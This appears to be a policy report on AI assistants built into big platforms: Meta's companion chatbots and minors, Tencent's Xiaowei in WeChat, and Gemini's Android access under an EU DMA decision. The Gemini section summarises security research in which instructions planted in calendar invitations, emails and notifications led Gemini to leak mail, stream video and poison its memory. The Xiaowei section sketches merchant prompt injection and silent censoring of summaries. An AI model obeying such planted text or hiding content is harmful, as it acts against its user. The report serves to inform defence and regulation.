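But Character.AI had similar problems without that advantage. It is a stand-alone service for talking to AI characters, and users can delete it without losing touch with anyone. In April 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) rated Character.AI and other stand-alone companions, including Nomi and Replika, an unacceptable risk for under-18s, several months before the group gave Meta AI the same rating. Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it. In October 2025 it announced a ban on minors, which Fortune (2025) linked to regulatory pressure. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed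 to settle lawsuits over mental health crises and suicides, The American Bazaar reported. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The lawsuits and the loss of its younger users may both have contributed.

This kind of lapse can therefore happen without bundling. A more likely shared cause is that both companies offered chatbots for companionship and let minors use them. Such chatbots can hold people's attention through romance and emotional attachment. Being able to leave does little for a teenager who has become attached to a character, or for a parent who doesn't know about it. Common Sense Media also gave Meta's stand-alone app the same rating as the assistant in Instagram and WhatsApp, which suggests that the problem was Meta's rules and model more than where it placed the assistant.

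Bundling probably affected who came across the chatbots, since teenagers had to look for Character.AI but already had Meta's. It may also have affected how the companies responded. Character.AI decided to shut minors out about three months before Meta suspended its characters, and Meta never withdrew its assistant. Part of that difference is reasonable, because Meta AI also helps with homework and other everyday questions. But Character.AI's business depended on its chatbots, while Meta could lose every teenager who used its characters and still sell advertising on Instagram. That makes it easier for Meta both to survive a scandal and to give up the characters. The comparison cannot show which effect was stronger, because the two companies differ in too many other ways.

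### What made Meta change course

Warnings from staff in early 2024 did not stop the chatbots. Meta responded more quickly to the press, deleting the passages about children in the same month that Reuters asked about them. By the end of August 2025, it was training its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm in conversations with teenagers (The Decoder, 2025).

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he demanded every version of the standards and asked who had approved them and how long they had applied. That August, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would answer for it if they knowingly harmed children. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered Meta, Character.AI and several other companies to explain how they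 tested companion chatbots and protected minors. The order was for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Meta announced its parental controls the next month.

Meta suspended the characters just days before the New Mexico trial (Fortune, 2026). Its stated reason was that it was building a better version. The timing suggests that the trial also mattered, but does not prove it.

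Meta lost both phases of a case in New Mexico. In the first, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, with a penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In the second, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August 2026 that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people, according to Ortutay and Yu (2026). The New Mexico Department of Justice reports that the court also rejected Meta's defence under Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

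The judge also ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, KSL NewsRadio reported. Meta had argued that the state's requests as a whole would violate free speech and duplicate its existing protections, according to News From The States. The duplication argument is weak for the chatbots, because Meta had already admitted to enforcing its own ban inconsistently. The order turned a company policy that Meta could change at will into a legal duty, though only in New Mexico.

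A much larger settlement followed on 26 August, when a federal judge approved Meta's agreement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, and Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). The states' complaints were mainly about Facebook and Instagram encouraging excessive use, not about chatbots. The settlement leaves lawsuits by injured individuals and school districts in place, PPC Land notes.

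Nothing in this history suggests that Meta acted because users were leaving, but the settlement does show it worrying about competition. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety features, including a daily time limit, according to PBS News. Meta may simply have wanted a smaller bill, but it also had reason to fear that teenagers would spend their time on other apps if only its own became stricter. In that case, the risk of losing users would have been a reason to do less for their safety.

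## Xiaowei in WeChat

People in China use WeChat, a super app owned by the Chinese company Tencent, for many daily tasks, including sending messages, hailing taxis and booking hospital appointments. Since June 2026 Tencent has been testing a built-in assistant, Xiaowei, that can do some of these things on request. Xiaowei can therefore reach further into people's daily lives than Meta AI can in WhatsApp.

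### What people lose by leaving

WeChat and its mainland Chinese version, Weixin, had a combined 1.449 billion monthly active accounts at the end of September 2026, according to Tencent's (腾讯) quarterly results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公佈* (2026). Some people have more than one account, so the number of users is probably a little lower.

Much of what people do in WeChat happens in mini-programs, small services that run inside the app and need no separate installation. Restaurants, airlines, hospitals and government offices offer them. Hu (胡, 2026) reports in *微信AI助手“小微”来了* that mini-programs had 973 million monthly users in early 2026. One account gives access to the mini-programs, the user's contacts and WeChat Pay, so a patient can book an appointment, pay for it and send the details to a relative without opening another app.

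People can replace parts of WeChat. Alipay, China's other big payment app, also has mini-programs, and most shops that accept one app accept the other. Contacts are much harder to replace, because employers, teachers and landlords expect to reach people on WeChat. Tencent also owns QQ, another large Chinese messenger, which has 533 million monthly active accounts.

### How Xiaowei works

People in the test open Xiaowei by tapping a pair of green eyes at the top left of WeChat's main screen or by swiping right. They can also open it from inside a chat, an article, a video or a file. Zhidongxi's (智东西) *正确使用微信“小微”的12个姿势* (2026) counted 12 such places in June, and by November there were more than 30. Xiaowei uses voice input by default. In the review *微信6年来最大改版*, technology blogger Wei Xi (卫夕指北) points out that it returns to voice input even after the user has switched to the keyboard, and that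 it keeps all requests in one continuous conversation. Both choices make Xiaowei easier to use for people who have never used a chatbot.

Most of Xiaowei's answers come from WeLM, a language model that the WeChat team developed, and some come from DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Xiaowei can send messages, start calls, change WeChat's settings and prepare money transfers. It can also summarise friends' posts in Moments, WeChat's social feed, and tell users which accounts they read most. Huxiu's (虎嗅) *微信6年来最大改版* (2026), a condensed version of Wei Xi's review, adds that Xiaowei can answer questions from records of the user's payments, exercise and locations.

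Tencent has been more restrained about private chats. Jiemian News (界面新闻), in *微信迎来史上最大更新*, found that Xiaowei could not read them on its own, but that a user could tap its button inside any chat to have it read and summarise the conversation. This protects people from an assistant that searches through years of their messages unprompted, but it protects the other members of a group less, since one person's tap lets Xiaowei read what everyone wrote.

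Xiaowei gets most of its practical use from mini-programs, whose developers decide whether to take part. *微信“小微”来了！* (Cailian Press 财联社, 2026) reports that on 8 June WeChat published a guide offering them an automatic mode and a development mode. In development mode, they build components that can appear in Xiaowei's window. Large services including the delivery company Meituan and the retailer JD.com have reportedly joined. On 17 June, WeChat Pay introduced a payment card designed for AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

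In June, Xiaowei still worked imperfectly with mini-programs. Wei Xi found that it often operated them by reading the screen, and that the user had to finish some tasks by hand, such as buying a cinema ticket. Jiemian News had more trouble using it with travel services, whose home pages are full of banners and pop-up offers, than with simple food-ordering pages.

### How far the rollout has got

Tencent began testing Xiaowei on 20 June with a small group of users. Stanciuc's *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (2026) reported that the company was aiming for a full public release in the third quarter, but it missed that target. In its results of 18 November, Tencent still described a limited test, which it had widened to more people and uses. That day its head of public relations gave the first figure for Xiaowei's use, 30 million people a day, according to Ifeng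 Tech's (凤凰网科技) *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026).

About 2% of WeChat's monthly accounts, or 30 million people, use Xiaowei on a given day. The share who have ever tried it is probably higher. Exposure is still small by WeChat's standards, though 30 million people would be a large audience for almost any other assistant.

It is unclear whether users can switch Xiaowei off. Hu found three items in its menu: its voice, the small tools people can ask it to build, and memory and privacy. Users can choose whether it remembers past conversations, but neither Hu nor Jiemian News describes a setting that removes it from WeChat. Xiaowei has its own user agreement, so people can presumably decline it and not use the assistant. Tencent may add an off switch before the general release, but for now people in the test seem to be in the same position as WhatsApp users with Meta AI.

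### Ordering a drink

Things could go wrong with an everyday order, such as when a user holds down the microphone button and asks for an iced latte with little sugar.

Wang (王, 2026) tested Xiaowei for a Guangzhou newspaper in *14亿微信用户的AI助手内测中 “小微”能干啥？* and had few problems with typed requests, but questioned how well it would understand dialects, strong accents and unfinished sentences. Older people are more likely to speak this way, and they might also benefit most from an assistant that saves them from navigating menus.

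The user or Xiaowei must then choose a shop. When Jiemian News asked for a drink from the tea chain HeyTea, Xiaowei let the user choose between HeyTea's own mini-program and Meituan's. Someone who asks only for "a latte" leaves more of the decision to Xiaowei, and a commercial preference could most easily influence the choice in such cases. Wei Xi's *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports from Tencent's November earnings call that the company plans to charge merchants a fee when Xiaowei's agent brings business to theirs. This gives Tencent a motive, but a fee that every shop pays at the same rate would give it little reason to prefer one over another. If some shops paid more, or if only some paid, Tencent would have a reason to put those first.

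Huxiu notes that Xiaowei already links to products in WeChat's own shops, and expects advertising and commissions to follow. These links may simply be convenient, and there is no evidence so far that Xiaowei has steered anyone towards a worse purchase, but users would struggle to tell if it had. When Jiemian News looked at how Xiaowei recommends articles, the assistant's explanation was that it relied on its training data rather than on readership. A language model's account of how it works is weak evidence, and outsiders cannot check it.

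Xiaowei then opens the mini-program. In Wang's beef pizza test, it stopped at Pizza Hut's privacy terms and waited for the user to accept them. People may well tap "agree" without reading, as they do elsewhere, but the stop at least prevents the assistant from accepting terms for them.

The assistant now has to read the menu and find the best price. It did part of this impressively, finding 26 vouchers in Wang's account, working out which one saved the most, and reaching a total of about 90.5 yuan (about $13) with delivery. But it missed an offer, visible to any human customer, of two pizzas for 89 yuan, the list price of one. This was probably an honest mistake, since the request was for a single pizza, but a user would have seen the same screen if the assistant had hidden the offer to benefit the seller.

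A dishonest merchant could also try to interfere at this stage through prompt injection. Xiaowei often reads mini-programs from the screen, so the merchant could, for example, put an instruction to add an expensive extra in a product description. WeChat reviews mini-programs and can remove offenders, so merchants have more to lose than the author of a random web page.

Finally, Xiaowei fills in the delivery address, which it took from WeChat in Wang's test, and the user pays. For transfers to friends, Hu had to check a confirmation card and type a password. At this last step, the user can catch a wrong amount or an old address, but won't learn about a cheaper café that Xiaowei never showed. Each confirmation makes the assistant slower to use, so Tencent will be under pressure to remove some of them.

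### When two assistants talk first

In September 2026 WeChat began testing "Xiaowei AI Social", in which one user's assistant contacts a friend's assistant and the two hold the first part of a conversation. The assistants might arrange a meal, compare calendars or find out whether the friend is interested in a plan. The users step in to give authorisation and make important decisions. The test was internal and the feature had no release date, according to TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature* (2026).

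This could be useful, since two friends can waste a whole evening settling on a time for dinner. But the assistant also has to decide what to reveal. To turn down Thursday, it might say that its user has a hospital appointment, or just that Thursday doesn't work. People decide this differently for a sister than for a manager, and the manager's assistant can keep asking. Even an answer about "preliminary interest" can reveal something, since people often prefer to leave an invitation open.

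A fault in one person's assistant also affects the other person, who may not have chosen to involve an assistant, and faults can spread further when many agents exchange messages. Because both assistants run on the same company's system, neither is likely to detect a mistake that both are prone to make.

WeChat has also been moving AI into personal conversation. Xiaowei can draft replies in chats, and TechNode's *WeChat tests AI-assisted writing and comments in Moments* (2026) reports that WeChat tested AI-written posts and comments in Moments in August. Wei Xi imagined a couple courting on WeChat, each sending messages written by Xiaowei. He concluded that this was less new than it seemed, since people once copied love letters from search engines. But he hoped that WeChat would never let AI give "likes", because a like would then no longer mean that a friend had seen the post.

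### Why WeChat shut out the Doubao phone

Xiaowei can do all this because it belongs to WeChat's owner. An outside assistant had tried to operate WeChat six months earlier. On 1 December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released a preview of its assistant Doubao on a phone made with the manufacturer ZTE. Doubao, already China's most popular chatbot, could read the screen and press buttons on this phone as a user would, in almost any app, without the app's cooperation.

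Within days, WeChat logged some users out or blocked them from logging in. ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Tencent said that WeChat had taken no special action and that the assistant had probably triggered existing security controls. Several banking apps and Alibaba's shopping and payment apps also restricted the assistant. On 5 December ByteDance announced that it would stop the assistant from operating financial apps and limit its use in games and in apps that reward people for activity.

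The security reasons are serious. Banking apps look for signs that someone other than the customer is controlling the phone, because fraudsters take over phones remotely and empty accounts. An AI agent that presses buttons produces similar signs. It can also see whatever is on the screen, including messages from friends who never agreed to share them with ByteDance. A prompt injection that reached an assistant with this much control could affect every app on the phone.

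ByteDance answered that the assistant acted only with the phone owner's permission and returned control to the owner for sensitive steps such as payment. That is a fair reply about consent, but it does not help a bank distinguish the assistant from a thief. The dispute is over whether the owner's permission is enough or the app must also agree.

There are also commercial reasons for this. When an assistant orders dinner for someone, that person skips the advertisements and recommendations that earn apps money, and the company that supplies the assistant learns what people buy. TMTPost (钛媒体) argues in *封了自家元宝，微信AI亲自下场* that WeChat does not let any outside AI product, even one of Tencent's own, exploit its users' social connections. In February 2026, WeChat blocked links to Yuanbao, Tencent's earlier chatbot, after Yuanbao offered people cash gifts for sharing them. WeChat said it did so because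 users had complained of harassment.

The Yuanbao episode makes WeChat's user-protection reasons more believable, because Tencent enforced them to its own disadvantage. It does not show that WeChat treats Tencent's products and outside products equally. Yuanbao soon returned as a contact and a helper inside WeChat, and four months later Tencent gave Xiaowei the most prominent corner of the main screen. Xiaowei also relies partly on screen reading, which caused Doubao so much trouble, although the mini-programs Xiaowei operates have opted in.

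### What WeChat opened to phone makers

In June 2026 WeChat let in some outside assistants. It had worked with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo so that the assistants built into their phones could send WeChat messages and start voice or video calls. Chang (2026) reports in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* that Honor's assistant, Yoyo, could already do so on some models. Apple's Siri had been able to send WeChat messages before, but Tencent had generally denied outside assistants deeper access to the app.

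The agent passes a request to WeChat through a connection that WeChat controls, instead of pressing buttons on the screen. This is safer because WeChat can identify the request as coming from an assistant and limit what the assistant may do. It also uses fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. According to TMTPost, a screen-reading operation uses tens of thousands of them.

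The opening covers only messages and calls. It does not let a phone's assistant summarise a chat, order through a mini-program or pay with WeChat Pay. It also does not let users replace Xiaowei, so someone who trusts Doubao more cannot have it answer when they tap the green eyes. ByteDance is not among the companies in the announcement, and a phone maker's assistant could lose its access if Tencent changed its mind. In Europe, by contrast, the Commission has required equal access for rival assistants on Android.

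### Chinese rules on what assistants do

Chinese competition law could support either side in a dispute like this. The Anti-Monopoly Law forbids a dominant company from refusing to deal with others, or tying products together, without a valid reason. But a plaintiff must first prove dominance, which is harder than WeChat's size suggests. The security company Qihoo 360 sued Tencent after Tencent made people choose between its messaging app QQ and Qihoo's software. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court found that Tencent was not dominant in instant messaging, despite QQ's very large share, because the market was changing quickly and users had alternatives. WeChat's payments and mini-programs tie people to it more closely than QQ did then, so a court might now decide differently.

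The Anti-Unfair Competition Law applies without a finding of dominance. ByteDance could use the law's ban on maliciously making products incompatible with a rival's to challenge WeChat. WeChat could respond that ByteDance is breaking the same law by disrupting its service or getting round technical protections to obtain its data. In 2021 the industry ministry pressed the big platforms to stop blocking links to one another, but that did not settle what an agent may do after following a link.

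The Personal Information Protection Law lets users withdraw consent to the use of their data. It also requires companies that target marketing automatically to offer either a version that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse the marketing. The E-Commerce Law requires platforms to label paid search rankings as advertisements. The purpose of that rule clearly applies if Xiaowei names one café because the café paid, but legislators wrote the rule for lists of results, and a spoken recommendation doesn't include one.

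The rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, govern what an assistant may write. They make the provider responsible for the content and require services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. TMTPost reported in early June that Tencent planned to begin a compliance approval process for its WeChat agent that month. Such reviews, which test for political values among others, give the company a reason to test before release.

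### Political filtering

The same rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or harms national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a second set, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse everything political, because the model also has to produce acceptable answers.

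Researchers have found the effects of the rules in finished models. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. In September 2025 the US standards agency NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. NIST is part of a government that competes with China over AI, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's and with what the rules require.

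Neither study tested Xiaowei. It probably filters too, because the same law applies to it and some of its answers come from DeepSeek. WeChat also has a long record of censoring messages. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found in 2020 that WeChat examined files and images sent between accounts registered outside China and used them to improve its blocking for accounts registered in China.

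An assistant could make filtering harder to see. When a chatbot refuses a question, the user knows there is something it will not discuss. If Xiaowei summarised a hundred group messages and left out the three about a local protest, someone who read only the summary might never learn of them. There is no evidence that Xiaowei does this. Such an omission would count as an alignment fault even if Tencent were only obeying the law, because the user wanted to know what the group had discussed.

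Competition does little to fix political filtering. Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen must follow the same rules, so a user in China who switches to another legally available assistant might get better recommendations but would still face the filtering. Tencent could not remove it by spending more on safety either, and a more thorough compliance team would probably make it more consistent.

### Strong rivals and a cautious release

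Tencent's strength in messaging has not made it the leader in assistants. TMTPost, citing the research firm QuestMobile, reports that Doubao had 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen had 166 million. Tencent launched Yuanbao as a separate app in May 2024, and it had only just passed 40 million at the start of the year, before the company promised a billion yuan in cash gifts to attract more users. In November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted that Yuanbao had done less well than expected and that the company had sharply cut spending on it.

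Xiaowei now has 30 million users a day, although most WeChat users do not yet have access to it. This daily figure is not directly comparable with Yuanbao's monthly one, and Xiaowei can do things that Yuanbao could not. Even so, the contrast suggests that it is much easier to find users for an assistant inside WeChat than for one they have to download.

Lau also acknowledged that Xiaowei is less capable than Meta's Muse, and said this was deliberate. Tencent wants an adequate assistant that it can afford to give to everyone, and plans to improve it as computing becomes cheaper. He expects Xiaowei to cost less per quarter, even with all 1.4 billion users, than Yuanbao did earlier in the year, largely because WeLM is a relatively small model.

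Tencent's caution fits the argument that a company confident of keeping its users can test for longer. It missed its own deadline, kept confirmation steps that annoy reviewers, and did not give Xiaowei free access to old chats. Wei Xi would like faster progress but accepts that WeChat has to be careful because it holds so much personal information. A serious mistake with payments could damage a business far more valuable than the assistant.

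Safety is only one possible reason for the delay. Zhang Yi, who runs the research firm iiMedia, told Hu that the small test let Tencent balance competition, computing costs and compliance. Tencent also has to avoid alienating the businesses that run its mini-programs, because they fear becoming invisible suppliers to an assistant. Tencent's new AI products reduced its operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, mostly because of research costs, but the company does not report how much of that it spent testing Xiaowei for faults.

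Tencent is also under pressure to hurry. Alipay began testing its own agent four days before Xiaowei appeared, and Tencent's shares had risen by more than 10% on 2 June on reports that an assistant was coming to WeChat. Lau told investors that AI could add considerably to WeChat's revenue and that the effect should become clear within 6 to 12 months. He expects Xiaowei to be as capable as Muse within 12 to 18 months.

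## Gemini on Android

ByteDance had to release a phone with ZTE before its assistant, Doubao, could read the screen and press buttons in other companies' apps. Google already supplies Android, which runs the phones of about 60% of mobile users in Europe, and gives its own assistant, Gemini, access that assistants from the app store do not get. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open that access to rivals. By then researchers had shown twice that a stranger could plant text that made Gemini act against its user. The Commission therefore had to settle who decides whether a rival is safe enough to get the same access.

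### What Gemini can do that an installed rival cannot

The European Commission's Q&A page *Alphabet specification proceedings* divides an assistant's work on a phone into four steps: being activated, reading context, acting in apps, and using the device's resources.

Holding down the home button, or the bar that replaces it on newer phones, opens Google's tools and gives them access to what is on the screen. Scott Morton argues that a rival without this access cannot adequately help. Gemini also responds to "Hey Google", because a dedicated chip constantly listens for those words. Google has not let other assistants use the chip this way. Someone who prefers ChatGPT has to pick up the phone and open the app, which is slightly inconvenient at a desk but unsafe while driving.

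Gemini can read context from AppSearch, a central store of data that apps have saved on the phone. Android ties this access to the role of default assistant, which only one assistant can hold, so a rival cannot use AppSearch alongside Gemini. Google's Magic Cue feature can also offer help unprompted. If someone's partner texts to ask about a flight, the phone can find the flight number in an email and suggest it as a reply.

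Gemini can act in apps in two ways. Some developers offer ready-made tasks, such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting, which Gemini can call directly. Otherwise, Gemini can operate an app as a person would, in a separate virtual window, while the user does something else. It can, for example, read a shopping list in one app and order each item in a supermarket's app.

Android includes small models called Gemini Nano that run on the phone itself, so they respond quickly, work offline and keep more data on the device. Other developers can use them, but have no guarantee of the performance that Google's own services get. Google's apps also get better conditions for running in the background, which an assistant must do to finish a task after the screen turns off.

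Rival assistants can also run on Android. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), writing for Google, where they work on Android's security, point out that tens of millions of people a day use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android, and that phone makers can build in other companies' assistants more deeply after vetting them. An ordinary app runs in a sandbox that keeps it away from other apps' data, which makes a downloaded assistant less useful but limits the damage when it goes wrong. Gemini's access to data has meanwhile grown without its users installing anything. In July 2025 it gained automatic access to phone and messaging data, according to PPC Land.

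### How planted text misled Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) tested what a stranger could do with that kind of access. Using only their own accounts, the researchers planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. They asked three Gemini-powered assistants (the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant) ordinary questions, such as which meetings were coming up.

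The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, in which Gemini deleted calendar events, spread false information, leaked emails and revealed the user's location. It also started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and it opened the windows and switched on the boiler in a flat. Some of this harm happened outside Gemini, in the browser or in Zoom, because the assistant could open other apps on the phone.

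Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical. They adapted their method from a security standard for cars, scoring each attack for the damage it could do and how easily someone could carry it out. The ratings are their own judgement, and a successful demonstration does not show how often the attack would work on other people. But the attacks needed no expensive equipment or inside knowledge of Google's systems.

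The researchers told Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google required more confirmations for sensitive actions, handled web links more strictly and added classifiers, which are programs that try to detect planted instructions. The researchers rated the risk that remains with such defences as very low to medium.

In 2026 Or Yair, one of the three and a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, got past the new defences, this time using phone notifications, which Gemini can read and answer. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* lists WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and text messages among the possible routes. A planted message could change what Gemini said aloud, appear to come from a trusted contact, or trigger other tools. It could also put false information in Gemini's long-term memory, where it might affect conversations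 long afterwards. Google responded by improving its classifiers. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

Google took both reports seriously. Its classifiers run on its servers, so it could improve them for everyone without waiting for people to update their phones, which is an advantage of having a large owner. But Google had tested its first set of defences extensively, and an outsider still bypassed them about a year later. Prompt injection exploits a basic weakness of language models, so any assistant with this much access will probably need repeated repairs.

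### What the Commission ordered

The DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating-system features that its own services use. In case DMA.100220, the Commission spelled out what Google must do to comply, without deciding whether it had broken the law. The decision of 16 July 2026 is binding but carries no fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). It covers 11 features, and Google may require rivals to be certified before they can use five of them.

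| Step | Feature to be opened | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Being summoned | Holding the home button or navigation bar | No |
| Being summoned | Wake words that work at any time | No |
| Reading context | App data stored centrally on the phone | Yes |
| Reading context | Suggestions based on the screen, location and other context | Yes |
| Reading context | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
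| Acting | Ready-made tasks inside apps | Yes |
| Acting | Operating apps through the screen | Yes |
| Acting | Changing system settings | Yes |
| Using resources | The models built into Android | No |
| Using resources | A rival's own models on the phone | No |
| Using resources | Working in the background | No |

Google has to open these features on every Google Android device, including those that other companies make. It must not charge for them, hide them behind cumbersome settings or reserve them for the default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the features for Gemini, it must give rivals that function at the same time. Users decide which assistants may use which features.

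Google must have most of this ready with Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Scott Morton considers simultaneous listening important because people could then use different assistants for different jobs, which would weaken the power of a single default. The April 2026 draft set most deadlines for January 2027, so Gemini keeps its advantage seven months longer than the Commission first planned.

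The Commission also made the decision harder to enforce. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares it with the draft and finds that several requirements to provide a specific interface became requirements to achieve a result. Outside developers can test a documented interface themselves and complain if it doesn't work, but the Commission will have to investigate and judge whether a rival can do something as well as Gemini. Google also has to publish fewer of its progress reports, which gives rivals less chance to spot problems early.

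Rivals may not use the new access. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) considers this the most likely outcome, because the features will exist only on Android and only in the EU, and ChatGPT and Claude already have plenty of users without them. It cites the example of Apple, which did a great deal of work to let other companies' browser engines run on iPhones in the EU, but no company released one. The precedent is discouraging but not very close, because most people would hardly notice a new browser engine, but they would notice whether an assistant can book a taxi or only recommend a taxi company. Small European developers have the most reason to build for the EU, but they also have the fewest staff to get an assistant through certification.

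### How a rival gets certified

An assistant that fails certification could still answer when called and listen through the microphone, but it could use the three features that let it take actions only if the user chose to bypass the requirement. Most users probably won't, so certification largely determines whether a rival can compete with Gemini on the tasks that most distinguish Gemini from an ordinary chatbot.

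According to Wolters Kluwer, Google may require evidence that an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", such as prompt injection, that arise when software acts on its own. The developer may have to show that it keeps up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI and has procedures for checking how well its assistant resists them. Google may also require "advanced reasoning capabilities", a condition that concerns ability more than safety. None of these conditions sets a numerical threshold, such as the share of planted instructions that an assistant must resist.

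Google sets the detailed terms and must publish a draft for consultation by 1 February 2027 and the final version by 1 May, when applications open. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks. Google may not add commercial conditions.

Either Google or an independent certifier can assess an assistant. Wolters Kluwer stresses how much of this process Google controls, since Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. But Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that a certifier could admit an assistant "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". Both can be right about admission if Google chooses the certifiers but cannot overrule them on a particular assistant. The two accounts differ more on revocation, since Kleidermacher and Liderman ask for a power to revoke certificates that, on Wolters Kluwer's reading, Google already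 has.

Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause users severe and immediate harm. The decision does not define how strong that evidence must be. Wolters Kluwer notes that Google's existing system for disabling harmful Android apps has a record of false alarms. A mistaken suspension during launch week could ruin a small company, even if the company won its appeal a month later.

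Google would be judging the safety of its competitors, which is the main criticism of the scheme. In its earlier dispute with Apple over headphones, watches and other connected devices, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper could not decide at its own discretion who gets access. Wolters Kluwer finds the two decisions hard to reconcile. Its more charitable explanation is that the Commission sees assistants that act on their own as a different kind of risk from headphones.

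The studies of Gemini support that explanation. People cannot discover such a weakness by trying an assistant for a week, since it may work well until somebody attacks it. Asking for their consent helps less than it seems to, because people who see many permission requests stop reading them. Apple also warned the Commission that the risks of such systems "remain only partially understood". Apple has an interest in saying this, since the Commission could impose similar measures on the iPhone, but the two studies support the warning.

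There is thus a good case for testing rivals, but a weaker one for letting Google run the tests. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), written before the final decision, proposed tying deep access to certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. A public standard would remove Google's conflict of interest, but no detailed standard for these assistants exists yet. Kleidermacher and Liderman point out that the European standard for AI security published in December 2025 does not address the specific threats to assistants that take actions. For now, Google probably knows more than anyone about attacks on Android assistants, and has the most to gain from keeping rivals out. If Google published its test methods, others could use its knowledge and see when it was treating rivals unfairly.

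### Whether Gemini has to pass

Gemini does not appear to need a certificate. The Commission describes the conditions as limits on third-party access, and neither its Q&A nor Wolters Kluwer's account mentions a test for Google's own assistant. Like its rivals, Gemini must comply with the Cyber Resilience Act and EU data-protection law, but these are general rules, not tests of whether an assistant follows malicious instructions in a calendar invitation.

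Gemini was vulnerable in both studies while it had access that rivals will have to earn, although Google can argue that it already tests Gemini and is responsible for the security of the whole system. A calendar invitation caused Gemini to open somebody's windows, and Google would have had good reason to refuse a certificate to a start-up's assistant that did the same.

The rules may put some indirect pressure on Gemini, because the conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory. A rejected company could argue that Google demands more resistance to attack than Gemini itself achieves, but it would need comparable results for Gemini to prove this. The simplest solution would be for independent certifiers to test Gemini by the same method and publish the results. Users would then learn how well each assistant resists planted instructions, which they currently have no practical way to find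 out.

### Google's objections and its appeal

Google objected on the day of the decision. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers vet them, and that the Commission was removing this safeguard. Ribera promised the next day that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of the data they share (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says*). Nobody can promise that about the Android measures, because two attacks have succeeded against an assistant that Google had every reason to protect.

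Kleidermacher and Liderman made more specific objections in August. Their objections are most persuasive on live input from the microphone, camera and screen, which Google must open to apps without certification. The Commission requires the same user consent and awareness for rivals as for Google's services, so an app could not simply start listening. Still, it is odd that an assistant may need certification to turn off Bluetooth but not to follow everything on the screen.

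They also object to letting users bypass certification and give any app powers such as operating the screen. A bypass would protect people's freedom to choose an assistant that Google has rejected. But fraudsters are good at talking people through settings over the phone, and could persuade victims to use it. A delay or a clear warning might help, though some victims would go ahead anyway.

Twelve outside security specialists also signed their post. Several work for companies that test and certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+ and SGS. A stricter scheme could bring such companies business, so these signatories are not entirely disinterested, though that does not make them wrong. Critics also doubt Google's motives. Colville (2026), in *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*, treats the security argument as part of a campaign against the law.

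Kleidermacher and Liderman also argue that third parties "do not have the same incentives" to protect people's devices. This is partly true. If an assistant emptied bank accounts, people might blame Android, and Google would suffer even if another company had made the assistant. A developer with few users and little money has less to lose. But an independent assistant can lose users more easily than Gemini can, because its users chose to install it and can delete it. OpenAI and Anthropic also have large businesses that a serious breach would damage. The argument justifies checking unknown developers carefully, but it does not show that Google takes more care than its main competitors.

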